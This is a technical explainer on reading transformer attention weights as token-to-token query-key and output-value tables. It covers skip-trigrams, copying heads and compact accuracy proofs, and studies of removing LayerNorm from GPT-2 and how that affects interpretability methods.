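# LayerNorm, rotary position embeddings and path explosion: when attention weights can be read as token-to-token tables

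## A one-layer attention-only model, where the tables nearly work

A transformer language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are units of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and runs of spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often around 50,000. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are large matrices of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input.

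Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a model's weights what computation the model carries out. A single weight means nothing to a human reader because it connects internal coordinates that have no names. But some of the weight matrices have tokens as their inputs and another has tokens as its outputs, so multiplying the right matrices together gives a token-to-token table. The table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, and each cell holds a number that links one token to another, such as "Barack" to "Obama". We can compute it without running the model on any text. If such tables described a model correctly, we could look up which tokens attend to which and what the model then predicts, even for inputs that nobody thought of testing.

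How well the tables work depends on the architecture. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies a very favourable case, a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer. Ordinary language models stack many layers (GPT-3 has 96) and alternate attention with MLP layers, which are blocks of artificial neurons with a nonlinear function in the middle. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out, partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of the work.

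### What the model computes

The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary token. Each column is a list of numbers, 768 in the typical model here (12 heads times 64 coordinates each). If we write the token at position $i$ as a vector $t_i$, with a one in that token's slot and zeros everywhere else, the lookup is the product $x_i = W_E t_i$.

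The vector $x_i$ is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the running vector into one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

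With no layer in between, the logits at position $i$ would be $W_U W_E t_i$. The matrix $W_U W_E$ is a weight product, meaning that it is computed by multiplying trained weight matrices together without running the model. Here it is already an exact token-to-token table, in which each token's column holds the scores of all possible successors. Because the logits depend only on the current token, such a model can at best approximate, on a logarithmic scale, how often each token follows each other one in the training text. Larger transformers still contain this direct term, which covers what the other parts leave over. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often holds pairs that no general rule of grammar would supply, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Despite the name "unembedding", $W_U W_E$ should not be close to the identity matrix, because the model would then predict that every token repeats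 itself.

An attention layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It consists of heads, here 12, which work in parallel and whose outputs simply add up. Each head has four matrices of its own. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compress a residual stream vector of 768 numbers into 64: a query, a key and a value. The remaining one, $W_O$, expands 64 numbers back into 768. For an attending position $i$ and an attended position $j$, which may be $i$ itself or any earlier one, the head computes an attention score, the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$:

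$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j).$$

In practice the score is also divided by the square root of the head size, which doesn't affect the argument. A softmax over all permitted $j$ turns the scores of position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$.

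### Multiplying out the weights

Nothing in the step from residual stream to score requires one to keep the query and the key apart. As a matrix product the score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the two matrices matter only through the query-key product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. This is a bilinear form, a function of two vectors that is linear in each when one holds the other fixed. In a one-layer model the head reads embeddings straight from the lookup (position and normalisation complicate this slightly, as explained further down), so one can put $W_E t_i$ for $x_i$ and get

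$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_E\right) t_j .$$

The matrix in brackets is the head's query-key table. Multiplying it by $t_i$ on the left and $t_j$ on the right selects the cell in the attending token's row and the attended token's column.

The same substitution works on the output side. At position $i$ the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, in which $W_O$ and $W_V$ again appear only together, as the output-value product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Following each head's output through to the logits, and adding the direct term, gives the whole model in one line, with $h$ running over the heads:

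$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U\, W^h_{OV}\, W_E\right) t_j .$$

This step, called path expansion, rewrites a layered model as a sum with one term for each route from input token to output. There are 13 routes here, the direct one and one through each of the 12 heads. The matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ is the head's output-value table. The column for a given token lists how much the head raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token when it attends fully to the given token. Much of the literature uses the names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" for what these two tables express.

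Running the model with these tables would be very slow. A 768 by 768 query-key product contains no more information than the two 64 by 768 matrices it is made from, and the 50,000-wide table adds only the embeddings. The tables are useful because they make the model easier to understand. The query-key table determines the attention scores, and the output-value table determines how attending to a token affects the prediction. The attending token affects a head's output only through the weight $A_{ij}$, so if two different tokens attend to the same earlier token with equal weight, the head adds the same contribution from that token to both predictions.

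### Skip-trigrams and the size of a table

One reads the two tables together by picking a token and looking at its column in each. In one head that Elhage and colleagues looked at, the query-key column for " Israel" has a large entry in the row for the fragment " K", so a position that holds " K" gives a high score to an earlier " Israel". The output-value column for " Israel" has a large entry for the fragment "nes". So when a text has mentioned Israel and reaches " K", the head raises the probability of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The three tokens form a skip-trigram, a pattern A … B → C in which any amount of text may stand between A and B.

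Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a table of token pairs and a collection of skip-trigrams for each head. They searched the tables for the largest entries and found many that made sense, including patterns for LaTeX, HTML and code indentation. Many entries reflect quirks in how the tokenizer splits text. Others, such as the Knesset one, are opaque without outside knowledge. For these, Elhage and colleagues recommend typing the fragments into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

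The tables are too large to read in full. With 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion cells. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, two per head plus the direct one, for a total of more than 60 billion cells. These cells are all computed from about 2.4 million weights in the heads and about 38 million each in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so they are far from independent, and a good summary should exist. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a huge linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but there is too much content for anyone to hold in their head.

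### Ten of twelve heads appear to copy

Their most successful summary concerns copying. In a copying head, the output-value table raises the logit of the token the head attends to, and the query-key table steers attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads copy indirectly, again because of the tokenizer. " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" and "alph". Certain heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

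Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without inspecting individual cells of the tables. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only scales, $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. An output-value table maps tokens to tokens, so a positive real $\lambda$ means that when the head attends to a certain mixture of tokens, it raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture might be a group such as the plural nouns, whose members raise one another's logits. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the one-layer model, the eigenvalues were so predominantly positive that 10 of the 12 heads counted as significantly copying, and inspecting the expanded tables by eye gave the same impression. The tables are large, but computing their eigenvalues takes little compute. $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero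 eigenvalues, so one can regroup the factors and work with a 64-by-64 matrix.

Positive eigenvalues are weaker evidence than they look, however. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, yet attending to token one lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average over the vocabulary, but not for any particular token. The paper acknowledges this, and also examines the diagonal directly and counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures supported the same conclusion, but the paper expresses doubt that any of them captures what copying should mean.

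### Why "keep … at bay" brings "keep … in bay" with it

Splitting skip-trigrams over two tables can force a head to support unwanted ones. Suppose a single head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". For the first, "in" has to attend to "keep", and the output-value column of "keep" has to raise "mind". For the second, "at" has to attend to "keep", and the same column has to raise "bay". Because the column is the same whichever token attends to "keep", the head must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at".

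A head can represent only functions of three tokens that factor as $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is the attended token, $b$ the attending token and $c$ the predicted token. An unrestricted table over three tokens would need $50{,}000^3$ cells, about $1.25\times10^{14}$. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this sort among the largest entries. They were understandably pleased, because the weights explain a mistake that would be baffling from the model's behavior alone. They did not measure how much such errors worsen the model's predictions.

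Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, derive the same restriction theoretically. They study attention without the softmax and show that a single layer can exactly represent any function of the form $\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, w_{x_j}$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the tokens at two positions and $w$ is the effect of the attended one. This effect depends only on the attended token, as with the single column of "keep". They propose a different module, HyperAttention, for interactions among three or more tokens. They also show that representing every such pairwise function exactly requires an embedding with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The models of Elhage and colleagues have 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens, and each head passes everything through 64. Training therefore cannot set each cell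 of such a table independently, and some cells must be by-products of others.

A single head makes the "in bay" error, but a layer with two heads can avoid it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, uses the term "OV-incoherent" for skip-trigrams in which several tokens attend back to the same token and the right continuation depends on which of them attends. When small one-layer models were trained on more of these incompatible skip-trigrams than they had heads, each skip-trigram was spread over at least two heads. The notes did not yet explain how the heads together produced the right answers.

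That explanation followed two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Suppose digits stand for tokens, and the training text contains the skip-trigrams 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. Head A always attends to the present token, and raises the logit of 4 after 1 and of 5 after 2, whether or not a 0 came earlier. Head B attends to 0 if the text contains one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, head B attends to the present token and writes the exact negative of head A's output, so head A affects the prediction only when a 0 came earlier. Two heads can implement many incompatible skip-trigrams in this way with zero loss.

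Someone who read only head A's tables would conclude that 4 follows 1 unconditionally. The prediction actually depends on the token 0, but 0 has no effect through either head's output-value table, because head A does not attend to 0 and head B writes nothing when it attends to 0. The heads of models trained on the task are even messier, since they divide the skip-trigrams between them instead of taking on these two distinct roles.

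*Indirect object identification*, a task closer to natural language, gives a similar picture. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a coat to" with "Anna". Shifting a name's logit by the same fixed amount for every mention cannot solve this, because a positive shift favours Paul, who appears twice, and a negative shift favours names that do not appear. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer model with two heads, no MLP layers and no normalisation reaches perfect accuracy. One head's contribution is additive, the other's is contrastive, and together they produce the answer. Here too, the weights contain all the tables, but one has to read them together.

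### The softmax compares a whole row

The discussion so far has ignored that an attention weight depends on more than its query-key cell. The cell gives a score, and the softmax turns scores into weights by comparing all the scores for one attending position. Suppose a position attends over two tokens with scores 2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the position also attends over a third token with score 4, the weight on the token with score 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.12, although its cell is unchanged. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, but they do not pursue the point.

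Scores in different rows are therefore not comparable. Adding 10 to every cell in one attending token's row multiplies all its exponentials by $e^{10}$, but the factor cancels in the division, so no prediction changes. A search for the largest cells in the whole table can therefore pick out a row only because all its scores are high. Subtracting each row's average first raises the problem of which average to use. An average over all 50,000 tokens includes thousands that hardly ever occur near the attending token, and an average weighted by how often they do occur depends on text, which the method was supposed to do without. Elhage and colleagues say that there is no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

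Because of the softmax, a one-layer model can also compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Let the text be one of four strings, "p r :", "p s :", "q r :" or "q s :", and let the right continuation be Y after "p r :" and "q s :" and N after the other two. In a sum of skip-trigrams each earlier token makes a fixed contribution in favour of Y, say $u_p$, $u_q$, $u_r$ and $u_s$. Then $u_p+u_r$ and $u_q+u_s$ would both have to be positive, and $u_p+u_s$ and $u_q+u_r$ both negative. That is impossible, since each pair of sums adds up to the same total. (A constant contribution from the colon does not help, for the same reason.)

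Two attention heads can do this easily. The first gives q a very high score and p a very low one, and its output-value column for q is zero. If q is present, it takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. Otherwise the head attends to r or s, and writes Y for r and N for s. The second head does the same with p and q swapped and Y and N swapped. The columns for p and q are zero in both output-value tables, so a reader who looked only at those tables would miss that each token switches off one head. A head in a real language model could use programming keywords this way to suppress skip-trigrams that are only valid in prose. To find out whether a given head does this, one has to compare the scores of tokens that occur together in actual text, because no single cell shows it.

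Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that justifies reading the two tables separately. We run the model on a text once and record every head's attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns replacing the computed ones. In the second run the $A_{ij}$ are constants, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The output-value tables are exact under this condition, and the query-key tables are exact as tables of scores. Neither table covers the step from scores to patterns, which can only be computed for a particular text.

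### Proving a model's accuracy from its tables

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much one can conclude from the tables despite the softmax. Their test was stricter than inspecting only the large entries. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head attention-only models, without any normalisation layer, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. With a vocabulary of 64, a token-to-token table has 4,096 cells, few enough to print on a page. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

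The tables show plainly that the head attends to the largest number and copies it. In the query-key table, all rows are nearly alike, so it hardly matters which integer attends. Within a row, the score rises by about 1.24 from each integer to the next, so after the softmax an integer gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it. The output-value table has its largest entries on the diagonal for all but about the seven smallest integers. This is where the skip-trigram reading works best, and Gross and colleagues then asked how well it serves as a proof, meaning a calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs.

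Running a model on every one of the 16.8 million sequences proves its accuracy exactly and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof that works from the tables takes about $2^{25}$, some four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. It has to check triples of tokens (the true maximum, the attending token, and one competitor), because the softmax weighs the maximum against whatever else is in the row. The number of operations therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, that would be the same $1.25\times10^{14}$ combinations that the factored tables seemed to have avoided. Proofs that need less computation, because they replace parts of this checking with simpler bounds or simplified descriptions of the tables, guaranteed about 70% at best. A proof must cover the worst case for whatever the description leaves out, and small unexplained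 remainders in several matrices add up to a large worst case even when they nearly cancel in practice.

So the tables do support a strong guarantee here, but most of its strength comes from their exact values. The one-sentence summary, "attend to the largest and copy", supports a considerably weaker guarantee, even though this model has only 64 tokens and no normalisation.

### What makes the substitution legitimate

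The derivation of the tables replaced the vector that a head reads with a column of $W_E$. This replacement needs justifying for the models of Elhage and colleagues, because they apply LayerNorm every time a layer reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by fixed weights are linear operations, and the bias is a constant, so one can absorb, or "fold", all three into the neighbouring matrices. The division can't be folded in this way, because the divisor, called the normalisation scale, changes with the input.

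In the first layer, the input at each position is always one of about 50,000 embedding columns. Elhage and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm to every column in advance and use the resulting matrix in place of $W_E$ when they build a head's tables. This is exact. In a deeper layer, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads, so LayerNorm's scale depends on the rest of the text and can't be computed in advance.

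Even the one-layer model has one such scale, applied after the heads have added their outputs to the residual stream and before the unembedding. It does little damage because it multiplies the direct term and all 12 head terms at a position by the same number. This makes the whole prediction sharper or flatter but leaves the relative sizes of the contributions unchanged.

Position is the other thing that could have spoiled the lookup. Many transformers add a position vector to each embedding at the very start. The residual stream then holds a sum of token and position, and the normalisation scale depends on both. The models here add fixed sinusoidal position vectors only to the input of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so that the residual stream and the values stay free of position. With $e_i$ for the normalised embedding and $p_i$ for the position vector, the score becomes

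$$(e_i+p_i)^\top W_{QK}(e_j+p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\,p_j .$$

The term $e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j$ is the cell of the query-key table, and it has the same value wherever the two tokens stand in the text. Position contributes separate added terms, which can be large. Each one-layer model had a few mainly positional heads, including one that attends to the present or the previous token almost regardless of what the tokens are. For such a head, the query-key table is correct but of little use for predicting where the head attends. The integer models of Gross and colleagues do put learned position vectors into the residual stream, but the score can still be separated in the same way because there is no normalisation to mix the parts. The positional part of the score was negligible in those models, and deleting it left accuracy at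 99.93%. Rotary position embeddings, now common in large models, rotate the query and the key according to position instead of adding a separate term, which changes the token-with-token term itself.

The small number of routes helps as much as any of this. Thirteen terms are few enough to go through one by one. With a single layer, no head receives another head's output, so they all read the same embeddings, and each head's query-key table has only one term.

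A fixed token-to-token table therefore requires three conditions. Each vector that enters the weight product must depend on only one token, so that we can compute it in advance for the whole vocabulary. The product of the two vectors must not change with the offset, which is the distance in tokens between the attending and attended positions. And the expansion must have few enough terms for a person to inspect.

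## GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm

Researchers have tried many interpretability methods on GPT-2, a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019, ranging from 124 million parameters (Small) to 1.5 billion (XL). GPT-2 alternates attention and MLP layers, with a LayerNorm before each layer and another before the unembedding, for a total of 25 in GPT-2 Small. Only the first LayerNorm has inputs that could be listed in advance, one vector for each combination of token and position. The scales of all the others depend on the rest of the text.

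### What folds into the weights

For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_k x_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, which then stay fixed. (In practice the root also contains a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying $x$ by the fixed matrix $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Applying the gain amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix $G$ with the entries of $\gamma$. A weight matrix $W$ that reads the normalised vector therefore computes

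$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac1\sigma\,(WGP)\,x+W\beta .$$

Folding replaces $W$ by $WGP$ and adds $W\beta$ to the layer's bias, which leaves only the factor $1/\sigma$. RMSNorm, which most newer open models use, has no mean subtraction and no $\beta$, and divides by the root mean square. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that after folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both divide the vector by its own scale. From here on, $x_i$ is the residual stream vector at position $i$ with its mean subtracted, and the weight products include the gains.

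### A key's scale can change which token wins

With the scales written out, and biases left aside for the moment, the attention score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

The query's scale $\sigma_i$ divides every score in the row of position $i$ by the same number. A large $\sigma_i$ spreads the attention more evenly and a small one concentrates it, but the ranking of the attended tokens stays the same. The key's scale $\sigma_j$ differs from one attended token to the next, so it can change the ranking.

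Suppose the raw products of one query with two keys are 4 and 3, and the query's scale is 1. If both keys also have scale 1, the first token gets 73% of the attention. If the first key has scale 2 instead, its product is divided by 2, so the scores become 2 and 3 and the second token gets 73%. Doubling the query's scale as well halves both scores to 1 and 1.5, which reduces the second token's share to 62% but leaves it ahead. A query-key table contains only the 4 and the 3, so the first token ranks higher in the table even though the second gets more attention.

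GPT-2's query and key maps have bias vectors, and folding adds $W\beta$ to them. If $c$ is the constant part of the query, the score contains an extra term $c^\top W_K x_j/\sigma_j$, which favours some keys regardless of the attending token. The query's scale $\sigma_i$ does not divide this term, so a large $\sigma_i$ weakens only the part of the score that depends on both tokens. This can also change which key gets the highest score. The claim that the query's scale affects only sharpness is exact for models without these biases.

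The output side has the same problem, because GPT-2 computes keys and values from the same normalised vectors. At position $i$ a head adds

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\frac{W_{OV}\,x_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens. In its output-value table, the first token's column has a 4 for "tea" and the second token's column has a 3 for "coffee". Each column is divided by its token's scale. If both scales are 1, the head adds 2 to the logit of "tea" and 1.5 to the logit of "coffee". If the scales are 2 and 1, it adds 1 and 1.5, so "coffee" gets the larger increase. The division preserves the ratios within a column, so the table still shows which continuations a token promotes most, but not how strong its effect is relative to other tokens the head attends to.

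### One scale for everything written so far

The scale is a minor problem only in the first layer, where each token has a fixed scale and one can divide each column of the table by it.

Suppose that in a later layer the embedding part of a key has scale 3 and contributes 15 to a raw product. On its own, it contributes $15/3=5$ to the score. If an earlier MLP layer adds a vector of scale 4 at right angles to the embedding, the squares of the scales add up to $9+16=25$, so the new scale is 5 and the embedding contributes only $15/5=3$. This happens even if the head's key matrix maps the added vector to zero. After the softmax's exponential, the drop from 5 to 3 reduces the token's weight relative to other tokens by a factor of about 7.

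Every component that writes to a position therefore affects nearly every later component that reads there, even those whose weights don't connect to it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give this as a reason why LayerNorm makes interactions between components hard to analyse. LayerNorm also makes paths of different lengths hard to compare. Suppose a head in layer 9 reads an embedding both directly and through a copy made by a head in layer 3. LayerNorm divides both contributions by the scale at layer 9, but it has also divided the copied one by the scale at layer 3, at the position it came from. If the weight products for the direct and copied paths have cells of 10 and 20, the copied path contributes more only when the layer 3 scale is below 2 (leaving aside the earlier head's attention weight), and that scale varies with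 the text.

### Treating the scale as a constant

The usual workaround is to hold the scale fixed. If we record the scales while the model runs on a text, the model's output on that text splits exactly into separate terms, just as a one-layer model's output does when we record its attention patterns. But a token-to-token table is meant to hold for all texts, so it needs an average scale.

Some evidence supports using an average. Heimersheim cites earlier observations that the scale in GPT-2 varies little between texts, except at the first position and at the end-of-document token, where it is much larger. But when Heimersheim replaced the scale with a constant in all LayerNorms of GPT-2 Small at once, the model broke irreparably, and its cross-entropy loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number). This loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual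 next token, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

Small errors in the scale thus seem to build up when they occur in every layer at once. A single head's table contains only that head's error, so it may still be a fair approximation. The failure is stronger evidence against long products that use an average scale at each of many layers.

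### Removing LayerNorm one block at a time

Gradually replacing the scales with constants does work, because the model can adapt. Heimersheim disabled one LayerNorm at a time while continuing to train GPT-2 Small on 500 million tokens, which took about two hours on a single processor. The normalisation that feeds values proved more sensitive than the one that feeds queries and keys, so the method treats them separately. The first token and the end-of-document token keep a larger constant until near the end of the process. The best resulting model has a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 Small that went through the same further training with its LayerNorms in place. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses are 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking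 the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. That would be a large drop in performance for a commercial model, but it is acceptable in a model made for study.

Baroni and colleagues extend the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replace $\sigma$ in each LayerNorm with a fixed number $\bar\sigma$, the average scale over all tokens in a batch at the moment of removal. This leaves a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold completely into the adjacent weights. They first remove the normalisation before the MLPs, layer by layer, then that of queries and keys, then that of values, and last the final LayerNorm. Between removals, they train the model further so that the loss settles again.

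The training objective also includes a penalty that grows when the scale of the residual stream before the final LayerNorm differs between positions. This pushes the model towards scales that a constant can replace. An earlier version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

In the table of losses, the "further trained" model is the fairest comparison because it was trained for the same number of additional steps, but with LayerNorm and without the penalty. The filtered version of The Pile omits sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters.

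| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| | further trained | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| | without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| | further trained | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| | without LayerNorm | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
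| | further trained | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| | without LayerNorm | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL | original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
| | further trained | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| | without LayerNorm | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText by 0.07 for the Small model and by 0.01 to 0.03 for the others. A rise of 0.03 lowers the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token by about 3%. Training for longer did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to have a small lasting benefit.

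The loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL on The Pile comes from a very small number of sequences. The median loss is 1.09, against 1.01 for the original model, and the two distributions are similar up to the 99.9th percentile. One of the failing sequences includes program code indented with tabs. Its loss jumps at a tab and later reaches several hundred thousand on single tokens. LayerNorm would limit the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, regardless of the residual stream's length. A constant divisor sets no such limit, so an abnormally long vector produces very large logits, and the loss on a confident wrong prediction can be arbitrarily high. A constant can replace the scale almost perfectly on ordinary text, but LayerNorm's division also prevents these extreme losses on rare inputs.

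### Direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues then used the models to measure how much error LayerNorm causes in existing methods. Direct logit attribution calculates a head's direct contribution to each logit by dividing the vector the head added to the residual stream by the final LayerNorm's recorded scale, then multiplying the result by the unembedding. They compared this contribution with the effect on the logits of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising the remainder again. The two can differ because subtracting the output also changes the scale.

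Suppose a token's raw logit is 13, of which the head supplies 5, and the scale is 5 with the head's output and 4 without it. The head's attribution is $5/5=1$. Removing the head lowers the logit from $13/5=2.6$ to $8/4=2$, so its actual effect is 0.6.

This comparison covered every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile, using the logit of the correct next token. In the original model, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). It was 58% in the further-trained model with LayerNorm and 0% in the model without LayerNorm, because a constant divisor makes the two calculations identical.

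The 49% matters less if one only wants to divide up a prediction the model has made. With the recorded scale, the contributions add up to the actual logits, and their relative sizes are correct, as in the one-layer model. The error arises when one uses a contribution to predict what would happen if the head were removed.

Removing LayerNorm did not make *attribution patching*, another common approximation, more accurate. Activation patching, the exact procedure, copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient, which saves running the model again for every vector. Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the indirect object identification task, patching the residual stream before each layer, where attribution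 patching is known to work badly. The errors were as large without LayerNorm as with it, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. The remaining nonlinear steps, the attention softmax and the MLP layers, must therefore cause most of the error. They would also remain an obstacle to describing the whole model with weight products.

### First tokens and confidence neurons

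The first token of a text is unusual in most language models. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of its residual stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. Many heads also direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, which is called an attention sink. In the model without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, and the share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. Most of the sinks remain without the unusual length, so they can't depend on it alone.

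In the original model, one average scale per layer is therefore badly wrong at the first position. If the scale there is ten times the usual one, the first token's embedding contributes about a tenth of the value in its cell of a query-key table. The attention that the position still receives must come mainly from the large vector that an early layer adds, not from the token's identity.

*Confidence neurons* show that GPT-2 also uses the division in LayerNorm. These neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights and make predictions less certain. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, which increases the scale that the final LayerNorm divides by and so shrinks all the logits. This effect doesn't show up in the product of their output weights with the unembedding, which gives only a nearly uniform shift in the logits that cancels in the softmax. Baroni and colleagues replaced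 the activity of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the one without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 2.53 instead of 2.86.

### Extensions beyond GPT-2

Two studies from 2026 support the finding that trained transformers can do without most of their normalisation. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) remove the normalisation in all layers at once. Each layer mixes the normalised vector with a fixed rescaling of the raw one, and during training a single control parameter moves the mixture from the normalised vector to the rescaled one. On GPT-2 they reach losses similar to those of Baroni and colleagues. Their XL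 model has a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile with every LayerNorm removed and 2.53 with the final one kept, so the breakdown of the earlier XL model was not inevitable.

They also trained small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories, using RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings, as most current models do. The loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5% when only the final normalisation remained, and by 0.8 to 1.8% when none did. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had a modified softmax and different MLP neurons, and the loss rose by only 0.009. The removal process gave the model 5,000 training steps that the comparison model did not get, so the true increase may be somewhat higher.

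Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final LayerNorm is harder to remove than the others. While it is in place, making the last residual stream vector longer doesn't change the logits. Without it, training can lower the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly by scaling up all the logits, and the vectors grow without limit unless a penalty stops them. This hardly matters for query-key tables, because the final LayerNorm comes after all the attention scores, so it can stay in place while the scales at every attention head's input are constant.

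None of these studies removed normalisation from a model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues also note that they did not test the extreme activations that occur in large modern models.

### What follows for query-key tables

When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation of queries and keys, the loss rose only slightly and briefly. This is the evidence that bears most directly on query-key tables. In some runs they could remove this normalisation from all layers at once, whereas removing the normalisation of values always required pauses between layers. GPT-2 does not seem to need a separate scale for each key to attend well.

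But the order of the removals weakens this evidence. The query-key normalisation was removed after the MLP normalisation, when the penalty had already been pushing the scales of different positions together for many steps. The largest jumps in the loss came at the beginning, when the MLP normalisation was removed. Removing the query-key normalisation first might have raised the loss more.

The fall in attribution error from 49% to 0% concerns the final LayerNorm, which divides everything at a position by one number, and is not evidence about query-key tables. The scale that can change which of two tokens gets more attention is the one applied to their keys. Baroni and colleagues did not measure how well a query-key table with a constant scale predicts attention, either before or after removing LayerNorm.

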